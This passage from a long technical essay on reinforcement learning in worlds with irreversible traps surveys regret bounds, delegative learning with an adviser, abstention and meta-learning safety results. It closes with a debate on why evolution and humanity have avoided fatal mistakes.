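For example, suppose there are many towns, each with its own harmful door colour. At first the agent does not know whether the colour, the handle shape or the height of a door matters. After practising in several towns, it knows that only colour does, so in the next town it can identify the harmful colour with one test in a practice building. Learning how to learn has reduced the number of tests it needs from many to one. But if the town has no practice building, that one test could kill the agent, so it cannot safely find out which of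 two colours is fatal.

Kosoy suggests that, as with her sequence of ever more powerful learners, the early levels might be safe to learn and might predict every trap in the later ones. That would rule out this last town. Her suggestion applies the shared-rule condition at each level, so it assumes that no level contains twins. The hierarchy makes the condition easier to believe if there is independent evidence for the levels, but the condition is still needed.

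Hierarchies may also make a different kind of regret bound possible. Most known bounds describe learning by trial and error, over many resets or many full cycles of the environment's response. Kosoy expected hierarchies to lead to bounds for agents that use a model to predict further ahead, without waiting for a full cycle. She proposed this as a research direction and did not prove such a bound.

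### Small models of large systems

The critic of Kosoy's optimistic prior suggested that environments can also share rules because small things often behave like big ones. A city resembles a nation in many ways, so a country could try a policy in one city and learn from the result without putting the whole nation at risk.

The resemblance can be inexact as long as the agent knows how behaviour changes with size. In a simple model, damp hay generates heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surface, so the temperature difference between a heap and the air grows in proportion to the heap's width. If a heap 1 metre wide is 15 degrees warmer than the air, one 10 metres wide is 150 degrees warmer and may catch fire. Someone who expects the large heap to behave just like the small one could burn down the barn. They could avoid this by measuring heaps 1 and 2 metres wide, finding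 differences of 15 and 30 degrees, and extrapolating to larger heaps. This still relies on the trend continuing beyond the sizes they have tried.

An algorithm's failure in a small test world is usually better evidence about its safety elsewhere than its success. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small grid worlds as minimal safety checks, and argues that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is also unlikely to behave safely in complicated real settings. An algorithm that behaves safely in them may still be unsafe in a larger world, which can contain dangers that the small ones cannot.

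### Analytic functions and "if" clauses

Kosoy also considered a mathematical property that would rule out twins entirely. A function is *analytic* if, near every point, a sum of powers such as c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … gives its values exactly. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are analytic. If two functions are analytic on the whole line and agree on even one short interval, they agree everywhere.

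An agent that knew an analytic safety margin exactly on one safe stretch would know it everywhere, whereas an agent that knew only a limit on the margin's slope could certify only nearby points. Knowing how a computer program behaves on one range isn't enough to know how it behaves elsewhere. The program can contain a clause like "if x is above 10, reverse the answer", which an agent can't detect from inputs below 10. The twins on the street of doors have this form.

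Kosoy thought this idea would be relatively easy to formalise for MDPs with continuous states, although finding the best policy in them is infeasible in general. She added that it might be related to the success of neural networks, but noted that the ReLU, one of their most popular components, is not analytic.

The difficulty is that "exactly" cannot be weakened to "almost exactly". Compare a margin of 1 everywhere with the margin

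1 − (x/10)²⁰.

Both margins are analytic functions, and between 0 and 5 they differ by less than one in a million, so no realistic instrument could tell them apart there. At 10 the second margin reaches zero, and at 11 it is −5.7. Two different analytic functions cannot match exactly over an interval, but they can match so closely that measurements there would not reveal a catastrophe elsewhere.

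One could also limit how complicated the function may be. Suppose the margin is a polynomial of degree at most d, and the agent has an estimate of the same form that is correct to within 0.01 everywhere between 0 and 5. The table shows how wrong this estimate can be at 10.

| Highest power d | Largest possible error at x = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 34 |
| 10 | about 226,000 |

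For a margin of about 1, the estimate is useful if the true function is a straight line or a parabola, but worthless if the function may contain a fifth power. The estimate's usefulness therefore depends mostly on the limit on the degree d, which the agent cannot confirm from inside the safe stretch.

Real dangers can also depend on sharp conditions, since engineers build fuses, locks and software to switch abruptly at a set point. In Plaut's medical example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for every spot above 3 millimetres, what an agent had learned from smaller spots might not carry over to larger ones. A better way of describing spots would treat these two as dissimilar, but someone has to know about the jump to choose it. Plaut replies that the agent only needs to be able to notice that a case is unfamiliar,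 and does not need the description itself. It is an open question whether existing methods can detect unfamiliar cases reliably.

Near misses would be excellent practice, because a driver who comes within inches of a collision learns that something was dangerous without suffering any damage. But Plaut points out that such cases are hard to describe with smoothness assumptions, because the near miss and the collision are almost the same situation and only the collision is irreparable. He lists learning from near misses as future work.

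### Whether learned caution carries over

Even if environments share a rule, a learning algorithm may fail to find it. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their agent moved around a 5 by 5 grid with one goal and one cell of lava. Lava did the same harm in every grid, and only the starting layout varied. The agent could make mistakes freely in training but had a single attempt at each new grid, where touching lava counted as a catastrophe.

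A standard deep-learning agent still walked into lava on new grids, even after training on 1,000 other grids. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks made catastrophes significantly rarer, as did adding a classifier that blocked moves it predicted to be catastrophic. Both changes helped even with very few training grids. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent solved fewer new grids with the classifier than without it, possibly because the classifier blocked too many harmless moves.

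Kenton and colleagues then trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels of a simplified version of CoinRun with lava. This time, combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. They suspect the cause is the longer delay between action and harm. On the grid, a mistake puts the agent in lava within one step, but in CoinRun the agent lands in lava several steps after a bad jump and can do nothing in mid-air to avoid it.

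Disagreement among the five agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, at least after training on only 10 levels. It was less useful ten steps ahead. Kenton and colleagues propose using such predictions to call for human help, but an agent that has jumped is already in the air one step before it reaches the lava, so the help may come too late.

The results show that an agent can behave perfectly in training and still behave dangerously in new environments that follow the same rule. They do not indicate how often a modern system would fail, because these agents were small by current standards. Training in more environments can help, and Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 similar grids.

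More recent work uses *meta-learning*, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) defines safety for the agent's physical state and its beliefs about the task together. An action's safety value is the probability that the agent will stay safe forever after taking it.

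In the street of doors example, suppose that only hell counts as unsafe and that the agent thinks red and green are equally likely to be harmful. Opening a door in a deadly building then has a safety value of 1/2. After the agent visits the practice building, opening the right door from the same place has a value of 1. An agent that maximises this value will therefore practise first. If its prior also gives equal weight to the twins, the value stays at 1/2 after practice, so the method depends on the training tasks to rule them out.

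Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version on a simulated running robot. In one experiment, the robot had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 that varied by task, without exceeding a speed limit of 1.5. It trained on 100 tasks and was then tested on 30 new ones. A standard meta-learning method often broke the limit, and a version that penalised average violations broke it less often. The new method kept violations close to zero and still earned competitive rewards.

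The robot had to learn when its target conflicted with the limit, but the limit was the same in every task, so the experiment did not test whether the robot could recognise a new kind of danger. Exceeding the limit was reversible, and the researchers counted the time steps on which it happened. Their theorems apply to exact beliefs and safety values, which the neural networks only approximate.

In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm tries on a new task satisfies the safety constraint, if the task is drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. The main assumption is that one policy is safe in every possible task, with some margin. The algorithm finds such a policy in simulation, along with a collection of policies that do well on particular tasks. On the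 new task, it starts with the safe policy and mixes in a promising one from the collection with increasing probability. It drops the promising policy if the results differ from what the simulation predicted.

The experience needed on the new task is proportional to the number of training tasks required to cover nearly all of the distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound. If tasks vary evenly along many independent dimensions, covering them requires so many training tasks that training offers little benefit. Six dimensions at a precision of 0.1 require on the order of a million tasks.

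The algorithm was tested on a 7 by 7 grid where the agent's moves sometimes went wrong, with a different error rate in each task. On 10 new tasks, it stayed within the safety limit, as did three competing methods, and its regret was about half that of the best competitor. Finding a policy that is safe in every task was easy because, in this grid, a policy that is safe at the highest error rate is also safe at all lower ones.

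The safety constraint applies to the average cost, and each trial starts afresh. If the safe policy has a margin of 1 and γ = 0.9, the first mixture runs the untested policy in about one trial in 21, which keeps the average cost within the limit. But if the untested policy led to a permanent catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 such trials would be about 91 per cent. To avoid irreversible harm, the agent would have to rely on the policy that is safe in every task, and someone would have to know that such a policy exists. The guarantee also does not cover tasks from a different distribution, which Ni and Kamgarpour leave to future work.

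## What an adviser or a safe default adds

The clearest guarantees for worlds with permanent traps rely on both an assumption about the world and a source of safe behaviour. That source may be an adviser, an outside agent the learner can ask what to do, or a harmless default action such as doing nothing. The learner at the two-button panel cannot safely find the good button by experimenting, but it can find it by asking a single question of an adviser who knows which button is good.

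An agent that asked at every step would be as safe as its adviser but would never become independent. The theorems therefore bound both the agent's regret and the number of times it asks.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy proved what was, to her knowledge, the first regret bound for an agent that can ask for help in a world with traps. The agent considers N hypotheses, each an MDP with finitely many states and actions. At each step it either acts or delegates to an adviser, who acts in its place. The agent then sees the adviser's action and the resulting state.

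Each hypothesis describes both the world and the adviser's behaviour in it. Under every hypothesis, the adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

1. It never takes an action that is a trap.
2. With probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

Kosoy calls such an adviser ε-sane, which is a much weaker requirement than being good at the task. Suppose a machine has ten levers. Seven are traps, and the other three give rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. An adviser that picks at random among the three safe levers gets an average reward of 0.5, but it is ε-sane for ε = 0.3. An agent that always delegated would also average 0.5. A better agent delegates until it has seen the adviser pull the lever that gives 0.9, then pulls that lever itself. It needs three delegations on average, and the chance that ten are not enough is under 2 per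 cent.

Kosoy's algorithm is a form of posterior sampling with a safety check:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it.
2. At each step, it looks up the action that this policy recommends. If every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action in the current state, the agent takes it.
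3. Otherwise, it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates when no action passes.

The check works because a sane adviser has no chance of taking a trap. An action that the adviser might take under every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe under all of them. This resembles the expanding safety envelope, with the adviser's possible actions replacing the lists of safe pairs. But an agent using the envelope has to stop when safe experiments reveal nothing more, whereas this agent can ask the adviser.

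At the two-button panel, a sane adviser presses A in environment X and B in environment Y. If the agent draws X as its hypothesis, it would press A, but it delegates because the adviser would never press A in Y. The adviser then presses the good button, which leaves only one hypothesis. Regret is zero, whereas without an adviser it is at least 1/2 in one of the environments.

### Why the agent stops asking

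The agent learns something each time it delegates. Suppose a hypothesis recommends an action, but the agent delegates because the action fails the check. That hypothesis has a probability of at least η, and if it is true, the adviser takes the action with probability above ε. Some other hypothesis, also with a probability of at least η, predicts that the adviser never takes it. The adviser's choice is therefore evidence about which hypothesis is right, and the average information gain is at least of order ηε.

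The agent's initial uncertainty, measured by entropy, is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order

ln N/(ηε).

With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300, up to a constant factor. The number does not grow with the length of the agent's life if η stays fixed.

The agent's own actions cause two other kinds of loss. First, it may spend an interval following a policy based on a wrong hypothesis. If that policy earns less than the right one would, the rewards are evidence against the hypothesis, so such losses cannot happen too often. Second, changing policy between intervals may leave the agent in an inconvenient state. It can recover because it has avoided traps, and longer intervals make these changes rarer.

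The remaining risk comes from step 4, where the agent may wrongly discard the true hypothesis. The probability of this is at most η(N − 1), which is 9 per cent in the example. The agent could then mistake a trap for a safe action. Kosoy describes discarding hypotheses as a way to let the agent take calculated risks, since otherwise a very improbable hypothesis could force it to delegate.

The threshold η must therefore fall as the horizon grows, but slowly enough to keep delegations rare. Kosoy lets η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the intervals lengthen at the same rate. For a long enough horizon, the regret under every hypothesis is then at most

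C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + k) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where k is the number of actions, t measures how many steps of reward a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is a constant. The bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the class is learnable with the adviser's help. To cut the bound to a tenth, the horizon must be 10,000 times as long, and the number of delegations then grows about tenfold.

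The regret bound is informative only at very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, and with C set to 1 for illustration, it falls below 1, the maximum possible regret, only when the horizon 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 276 million steps. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, and Kosoy expected that other bounds were possible, for instance in terms of the number of states.

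The first condition on the adviser is strict because even a very small chance of error by the adviser can lead the agent into a trap. Suppose the adviser takes a particular trap once in a million visits, and every hypothesis allows for this slip. The trap then passes the check in step 2, which requires only that the adviser might take the action. If the agent believes the action is best, it may deliberately take it at the next opportunity.

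### Avoiding catastrophe in unfamiliar situations

Assuming a finite number of states is also a serious restriction. An agent driving a car never meets exactly the same traffic twice, so if it had to ask about every new state, it would never stop asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that meets a new input x in each of T rounds and can act or ask an adviser. The adviser follows a fixed policy π\*, which need not be optimal.

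The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the adviser's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes μ, because in reality we can see only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was.

This total regret must go to zero as T grows. It isn't enough for the average regret per round to go to zero. If an agent makes 500 mistakes in a million rounds and each mistake carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the average added risk is only 0.0005 per cent per round, but the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving.

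To learn about inputs it has not asked about, the agent relies on *local generalisation*. This is the assumption that for some number L and all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π\*(x)) − μ(x, π\*(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side compares the agent taking the adviser's action for x with it taking the adviser's action for x′, both at input x. If L = 1 and the two inputs are 0.001 apart, using the action for x′ at x changes the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points.

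The assumption allows the adviser's action to change abruptly. An adviser may steer left on one side of a boundary and right on the other, but the wrong choice near the boundary must be at most slightly dangerous. At a cliff edge, the adviser's action is safe, but repeating its action from one step earlier is fatal. This violates the assumption unless L is very large or the description of the situation puts the two positions far apart. The agent does not have to know L or the description that makes the assumption true, but it must be able to tell how far a new input is from those it has asked about.

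Even with an adviser and local generalisation, the agent can fail. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 strips. In each strip, one of two actions carries no risk, while the risk of the other rises from zero at the edges of the strip to 1 in 20,000 at its centre. The safe action varies independently from strip to strip, so an answer about one strip gives no information about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 strips. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, although the adviser is certain to survive. In general, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the rate of asking goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1.

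The adviser's policy must therefore also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The class of rules "brake if the car ahead is closer than c metres", with one rule for each c, has a VC dimension of 1. The class in the example with strips has a VC dimension of at least 10,000, because it can produce every combination on a set of 10,000 inputs, one per strip, and the number of strips grows with T.

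A finite VC dimension is enough if no small region of inputs is too likely. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the theorem instead requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that sees the right answer after every guess. Under either condition, an algorithm exists whose regret and rate of asking for help both go to zero. With one-dimensional inputs, its regret falls as T^(−1/3) and the number of requests for help grows as T^(5/6), up to logarithmic factors. In this sense, if an agent could learn a policy where mistakes are harmless, it can also learn that policy where they are catastrophic, as long as it can ask for help.

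### From survival to reward

An agent might avoid every danger by never starting its task, so avoiding catastrophe does not ensure that it does well. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to reward in MDPs with infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent's and the adviser's total rewards when both start from the same state. If the adviser reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret includes every reward it misses afterwards, even though the agent could still count as asymptotically optimal.

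The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. The following figures assume a million steps, L = 1, and a policy class of Littlestone dimension 5.

**Learning from occasional questions.** An agent that learned the adviser's action after every step could use a standard algorithm and disagree with the adviser at most 5 times. If it instead asks at random on one step in ten, about 100,000 times in all, and learns only from those answers, the expected number of disagreements is at most ten times as large, or 50. This part of the method does not yet account for catastrophes.

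**From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** A second rule limits how much risk each disagreement can add. Before following the learned policy, the agent looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked the adviser about an unfamiliar situation and the adviser took the action the policy now proposes. If that state is more than a distance r away, the agent asks again and copies the adviser's action. Otherwise it follows the policy. By local generalisation, each disagreement adds at most L · r to the risk. With r = 0.001, 50 disagreements add at most 0.05.

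**From few catastrophes to high reward.** The algorithm needs no change for this step. Because the agent never observes the payoffs μ, its safety guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalisation. The proof uses μ to represent the chances of moving into particular sets of states, and shows that the agent's chance of being in any such set stays within 0.05 of the adviser's. The agent therefore reaches states almost as good as the adviser's, and acts almost as well in them. The total regret over T steps is at most (T + 1) times the total added risk. Here this bound is about 50,000, or 0.05 per step.

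The third reduction also requires local generalisation for transitions. If the agent copies the adviser's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next state may change by at most L times the distance between the two states.

The second reduction is where the dimension n of the state space matters. To cover a region of width 1 with answers at a spacing of 0.001, an agent with two actions needs on the order of 2,000 questions in one dimension. In two dimensions it needs two million, more than it has steps. The algorithm therefore uses a larger r when n is larger. With the best balance the proof allows, both the total regret and the number of questions grow as

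T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithmic factors and constants, some of which also depend on n. The table leaves these out, so it shows only how the rates compare.

| Dimension n | Regret per step, and share of steps with a question, at a million steps | How much longer the agent must run to cut both to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ times |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ times |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² times |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² times |

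The theorem shows that independence is possible in principle, but reaching it would take unrealistically long when the input is a camera image, which has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the agent a stock of earlier data, so that it does not have to cover the whole space with questions. Irreversibility does not cause the slow rate, since an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite-state MDPs in which the agent can recover from every error, has the same exponent.

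Kosoy's agent looks for the best among the actions it knows to be safe, so it approaches the best possible value even if its adviser is mediocre. The agent of Plaut and colleagues learns only to match its adviser. If the adviser has a positive trap density, an agent that enters traps just as often still satisfies their guarantee.

### Taking away one ingredient

Without the adviser, the two-button problem returns. The agent faces only one state before its choice, so knowledge about similar states does not help.

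Without local generalisation, the adviser is not enough. Suppose the adviser takes action 1 only in one hidden strip out of 10,000 and action 0 everywhere else, and any disagreement with it is fatal. An agent that asks for advice 1,000 times in a million rounds has about a 90 per cent chance of never asking about an input in the strip. About 100 of the million inputs will fall there, so always taking action 0 is fatal. If the agent guesses when to take action 1, it will almost certainly guess wrong, which is also fatal. The adviser's policy class is simple, with a VC dimension of 2, but Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret goes to 1 as the number of rounds grows.

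| Adviser | Local generalisation | Simple policy class | Worst-case regret over a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | At least 1/2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approaches 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Approaches 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approaches 0 |

Every row with an adviser limits the agent to asking for advice on a vanishing share of steps. An agent that may ask at every step needs neither of the other two ingredients.

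### Abstaining instead of asking

An adviser may be too expensive or too slow to answer in time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the adviser with the option to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input x and either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits to following a policy it learned earlier. That policy works well in familiar situations but may fail badly elsewhere. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

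The agent treats the distance ‖x‖ from the origin as a measure of how unfamiliar an input is. The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. At the origin, committing has a positive expected reward.
2. The expected reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.
3. The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

A safe default alone would not be enough. The agent that could wait at the two-button panel had a safe default, but it learned nothing by waiting. Here the first two assumptions guarantee a region around the origin where the agent can experiment without losing much.

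Liaw and Plaut show that caution is necessary. Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying each option once. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, an algorithm that commits in the first round regardless of the input can have infinite expected regret. But caution is not always enough. Suppose every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance T from the origin, and the reward for committing is either 1 everywhere or 1 − L‖x‖. An agent that never commits has regret T in the first case, and an agent that commits even once has regret of at least LT − 1 in the second.

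The algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there has a negative expected reward, after which it always abstains in that cube. It is therefore optimistic about familiar inputs and pessimistic about unfamiliar ones, much as Kosoy proposed separating the uncertainty that an agent can resolve with little loss from the rest. With T = 500,000, the radius is about 13. If L = 1, the expected loss from a single experiment is at most about 13, which is negligible over half a million rounds.

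The expected regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where the first term leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The second term counts the inputs outside the ball, where the agent may be passing up good opportunities. It grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution, but sometimes only slightly. For the standard Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, 4.8 per cent of inputs lie outside the ball at T = 500,000 and 2.3 per cent at a trillion.

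Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one-dimensional inputs from a normal or a Cauchy distribution. The reward for committing was either 1 for every input or 1 − |x|, where x is the input. A standard bandit algorithm did well in three of the four combinations, but with Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1 − |x|, it committed on extreme inputs and incurred enormous losses. The cautious algorithm did well in all four. These are illustrations on artificial data, with ten runs of each algorithm. The simulations did not include another risk-sensitive method, because Liaw and Plaut found none that would allow a fair comparison.

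Nothing in this model is a trap in the strict sense. A loss of a million points ruins a run of a million rounds but is negligible over a trillion rounds. Liaw and Plaut point this out and suggest MDPs with inescapable states as an alternative. The model also requires that doing nothing is always harmless. This assumption fits a medical program that can decline to give a diagnosis, but not a surgeon halfway through an operation, because stopping could harm the patient.

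### The regress of advisers

An adviser must have learned about traps somehow. Children learn from their parents which berries are poisonous, and the parents learned it from earlier generations, but humanity as a whole had no adviser. Kosoy observes that for any task people can do, they already have the prior knowledge a machine would need. That is enough for building a surgical robot, but a theory of why intelligence works at all must also cover the first learner. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no reliably safe adviser exists, it may be better not to use a learning agent, an option the first humans did not have.

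Kosoy answers the regress by bootstrapping from a safe baseline policy. The agent uses what it learns while following the baseline to expand what it can safely do. The baseline takes over the adviser's role but cannot do everything an adviser does. At the two-button panel, the agent can learn from an adviser's choice which environment is real. A baseline is a rule the agent follows using only the information it already has, so a safe baseline can only wait at the panel.

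A baseline would be enough if it met both of Kosoy's conditions for an adviser under every hypothesis. Any action it might take would then be safe, and in each state at least one would be optimal, so the agent could find the best actions by trial and error without ever delegating. The second condition rules out waiting forever, but it is very demanding because the first baseline would already have to sometimes take the best long-term action in every state the agent could reach.

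A learner that bootstraps in stages, as in the expanding safety envelope, needs less from its first baseline. But every stage then relies on warning signs or shared rules that connect what the learner has already tried to what it will try next. The baseline must also remain safe in the new situations this learning leads to, and a long record of safety in the old ones is weak evidence that it will. For example, lighting a flame is a harmless habit for people who live outdoors, but it becomes dangerous once their descendants learn to pipe gas into houses.

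The first baseline therefore needs a low enough trap density, both where the learner starts and where its early discoveries take it, and enough variety to make those discoveries. No adviser can confirm these conditions, so the grounds for assuming them must come from the process that produced the baseline, or from features of the world that make it hard to cause irreversible damage by accident.

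## Which assumptions fit evolution and human history

Evolution and humanity both had to learn without an adviser. Life on Earth has lasted for billions of years and *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years, so neither has yet made a fatal mistake. In 2018, Kosoy and the critic of her optimistic prior discussed why humanity had survived. She thought humanity lives in favourable surroundings, while the critic thought people had avoided the worst dangers by understanding them in advance.

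### Favourable surroundings or foresight

Kosoy's main premise was that a small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap. She found further support in evolution, which also works by trial and error. Over billions of years it has tried an enormous number of gene sequences, and none has destroyed all life on Earth. She found this hard to explain unless causing a lot of destruction is difficult.

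The critic pointed to two dangers that people have so far escaped by thinking. Governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, because these gases damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Nuclear-armed states have avoided nuclear war because each expects the other to retaliate. According to the critic, people can learn principles of thinking from experience, but these principles generalise better than learning theory can prove.

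Kosoy replied that by "learning" she means only that the agent starts without knowing its environment. The agent may think as much as it likes, but this does not help at the two-button panel, so foresight also depends on some assumption about the world. Chemists who predict what a gas will do in the stratosphere, for example, assume that it reacts there as it would under the same conditions in a laboratory. The critic agreed that an assumption of this kind is necessary and suggested the symmetry of physical laws, which are the same at all places and times. The critic rejected the assumption that destruction is hard to cause, or that the world is generally favourable.

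They also disagreed about whether human history resembles episodic learning in which each life is an episode. The critic objected that nobody is born knowing about CFCs, and that nobody could work out the necessary science and policy alone in one lifetime. If lives were episodes of reinforcement learning, the critic argued, newborns would already have this knowledge and there would be no need for history, which works by summarising data, building models and communicating across generations. Kosoy thought this took her comparison too literally. People can acquire earlier knowledge much more easily than they could rediscover it, and she was comparing only the kind of performance guarantee that the whole process satisfies.

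The critic answered the argument from evolution by noting that most species have gone extinct. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives the share as over 99 per cent. Even a low extinction rate can produce such a large share over enough time. Biologists had used a benchmark of one extinction per million species per year, and *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) gives evidence that the true rate is substantially lower. Even at the older rate, a species lasts a million years on average, and 99 per cent of the species alive at any moment disappear within 4.6 million years.

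Life as a whole survived because most of these losses were separate and new species replaced the old ones. Kosoy's claim about all life is therefore compatible with the critic's claim about species. But humanity is a single species, so damage that is local for life as a whole can wipe it out. The critic would not accept an outcome in which all humans die, or 99 per cent of them, just because the survivors might rebuild or another intelligent species might evolve.

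### Ozone, nuclear war and early physics

Kosoy gave two reasons why the success with CFCs is weak evidence against her. CFCs never gave a small group an easy way to destroy humanity, and as far as she knew, people acted only after some damage was apparent. The dates partly support her second reason. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But governments did not adopt the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to a worldwide phase-out, until 1987, two years after British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

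People foresaw the damage before there was a visible sign of it, but worldwide action came after the sign. The sign was useful because the damage had built up over decades and people could still stop it. Kosoy contrasted this with dangers that people have to handle correctly the first time.

Luck also played a part. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. The world could then have had an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

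Nuclear war leaves less room for correction. The critic argued that avoiding it takes continual mental effort and trial and error would not be enough. In Kosoy's picture of learning in layers, people already know enough to recognise nuclear war as a trap, partly from the smaller-scale destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

People can recognise a trap and still fall into it. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that more than seventy years of successful deterrence do not ensure that it will last. As more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chances of a simple mistake or a deliberate attack increase, and an arrogant leader may not believe that the other side can retaliate. Eighty years without a nuclear war is also too short a record to show that the risk is low. With 95 per cent confidence, it rules out only a constant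 yearly risk above about 3.7 per cent. At that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another century would be about 2 per cent.

Kosoy's example was early physics and chemistry, where experimenters could not rule out disaster but had few other ways to make progress. She knew of only two cases of anyone seriously worrying about disaster. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Decades later, people worried about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Both worries arose only because physicists already knew enough to identify a specific danger. None of these experiments ended in disaster, which Kosoy took as support for her view that some optimism is part of rationality.

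Part of this good record has a more ordinary explanation, which is that these experiments were new to people but something similar had already happened many times in nature. Lightning had been sending large currents through the air for billions of years before anyone built a battery, and cosmic rays had been striking the Moon with at least as much energy as the particles in the collider.

The atomic bomb had no such precedent on Earth. Physicists had to rely on calculations, which showed that the fusion reaction would die out. Those calculations were right, but calculations about bombs can go wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked reactions in one form of lithium.

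### Why most damage stays local

The critic offered a list of specific features that make many traps avoidable, in place of the assumption that the world is generally kind. Physical laws are the same everywhere, so what people learn in one place applies in another. They are also local, so an action directly affects only its immediate surroundings. Its predictable effects usually stay nearby and dissipate after a while, for example into heat.

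Although the butterfly effect seems to contradict this, the critic counted it as support, because nobody can predict how a tiny disturbance will change the weather weeks later. An agent can therefore treat such effects as random noise when it plans. Other effects average out over time. An earthquake destroys particular buildings and injures particular people, but its important long-term effects are totals, such as the production and health the area lost.

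A calculation from epidemiology shows what dissipation requires. Suppose each harmful event causes R further events on average, and each of those causes R more. The table gives the expected total number of events when one event starts the chain, including that first event.

| R | Total after 100 rounds | Total after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 64 | 87 |
| 1.1 | about 150,000 | about 2.1 billion |

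Most accidents have an R well below 1, so the damage stays small. Infectious diseases, forest fires and nuclear chain reactions can have an R above 1 until they run out of people to infect or material to consume. Random actions seldom start such a process, but an engineer may work for years to produce one. Dissipation therefore describes ordinary behaviour better than behaviour optimised to have large effects.

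The critic's list partly allows for this. When a small change has large and predictable effects, as in a computer, some agent has often worked to create and maintain the arrangement, so at least some agents can understand it. Kosoy thought this feature might extend the theory beyond reversible environments, but she did not know how to formalise it or whether the assumption is justified. One limit is that nobody understands a new virus in advance, even though evolution has selected it for spreading.

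Other assumptions on the list are that evolution gives animals genes that suit their surroundings and that parents make those surroundings safer. Another is that when many copies of an agent try different strategies, the successful ones can take over the resources of those that fail. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar arrangement, in which a slow outer level of learning constrains a faster inner learner that may be pursuing the wrong thing. The outer level works through death or bankruptcy and responds to real results. Either kind of competition protects the group as a whole only if no single event can ruin every competitor.

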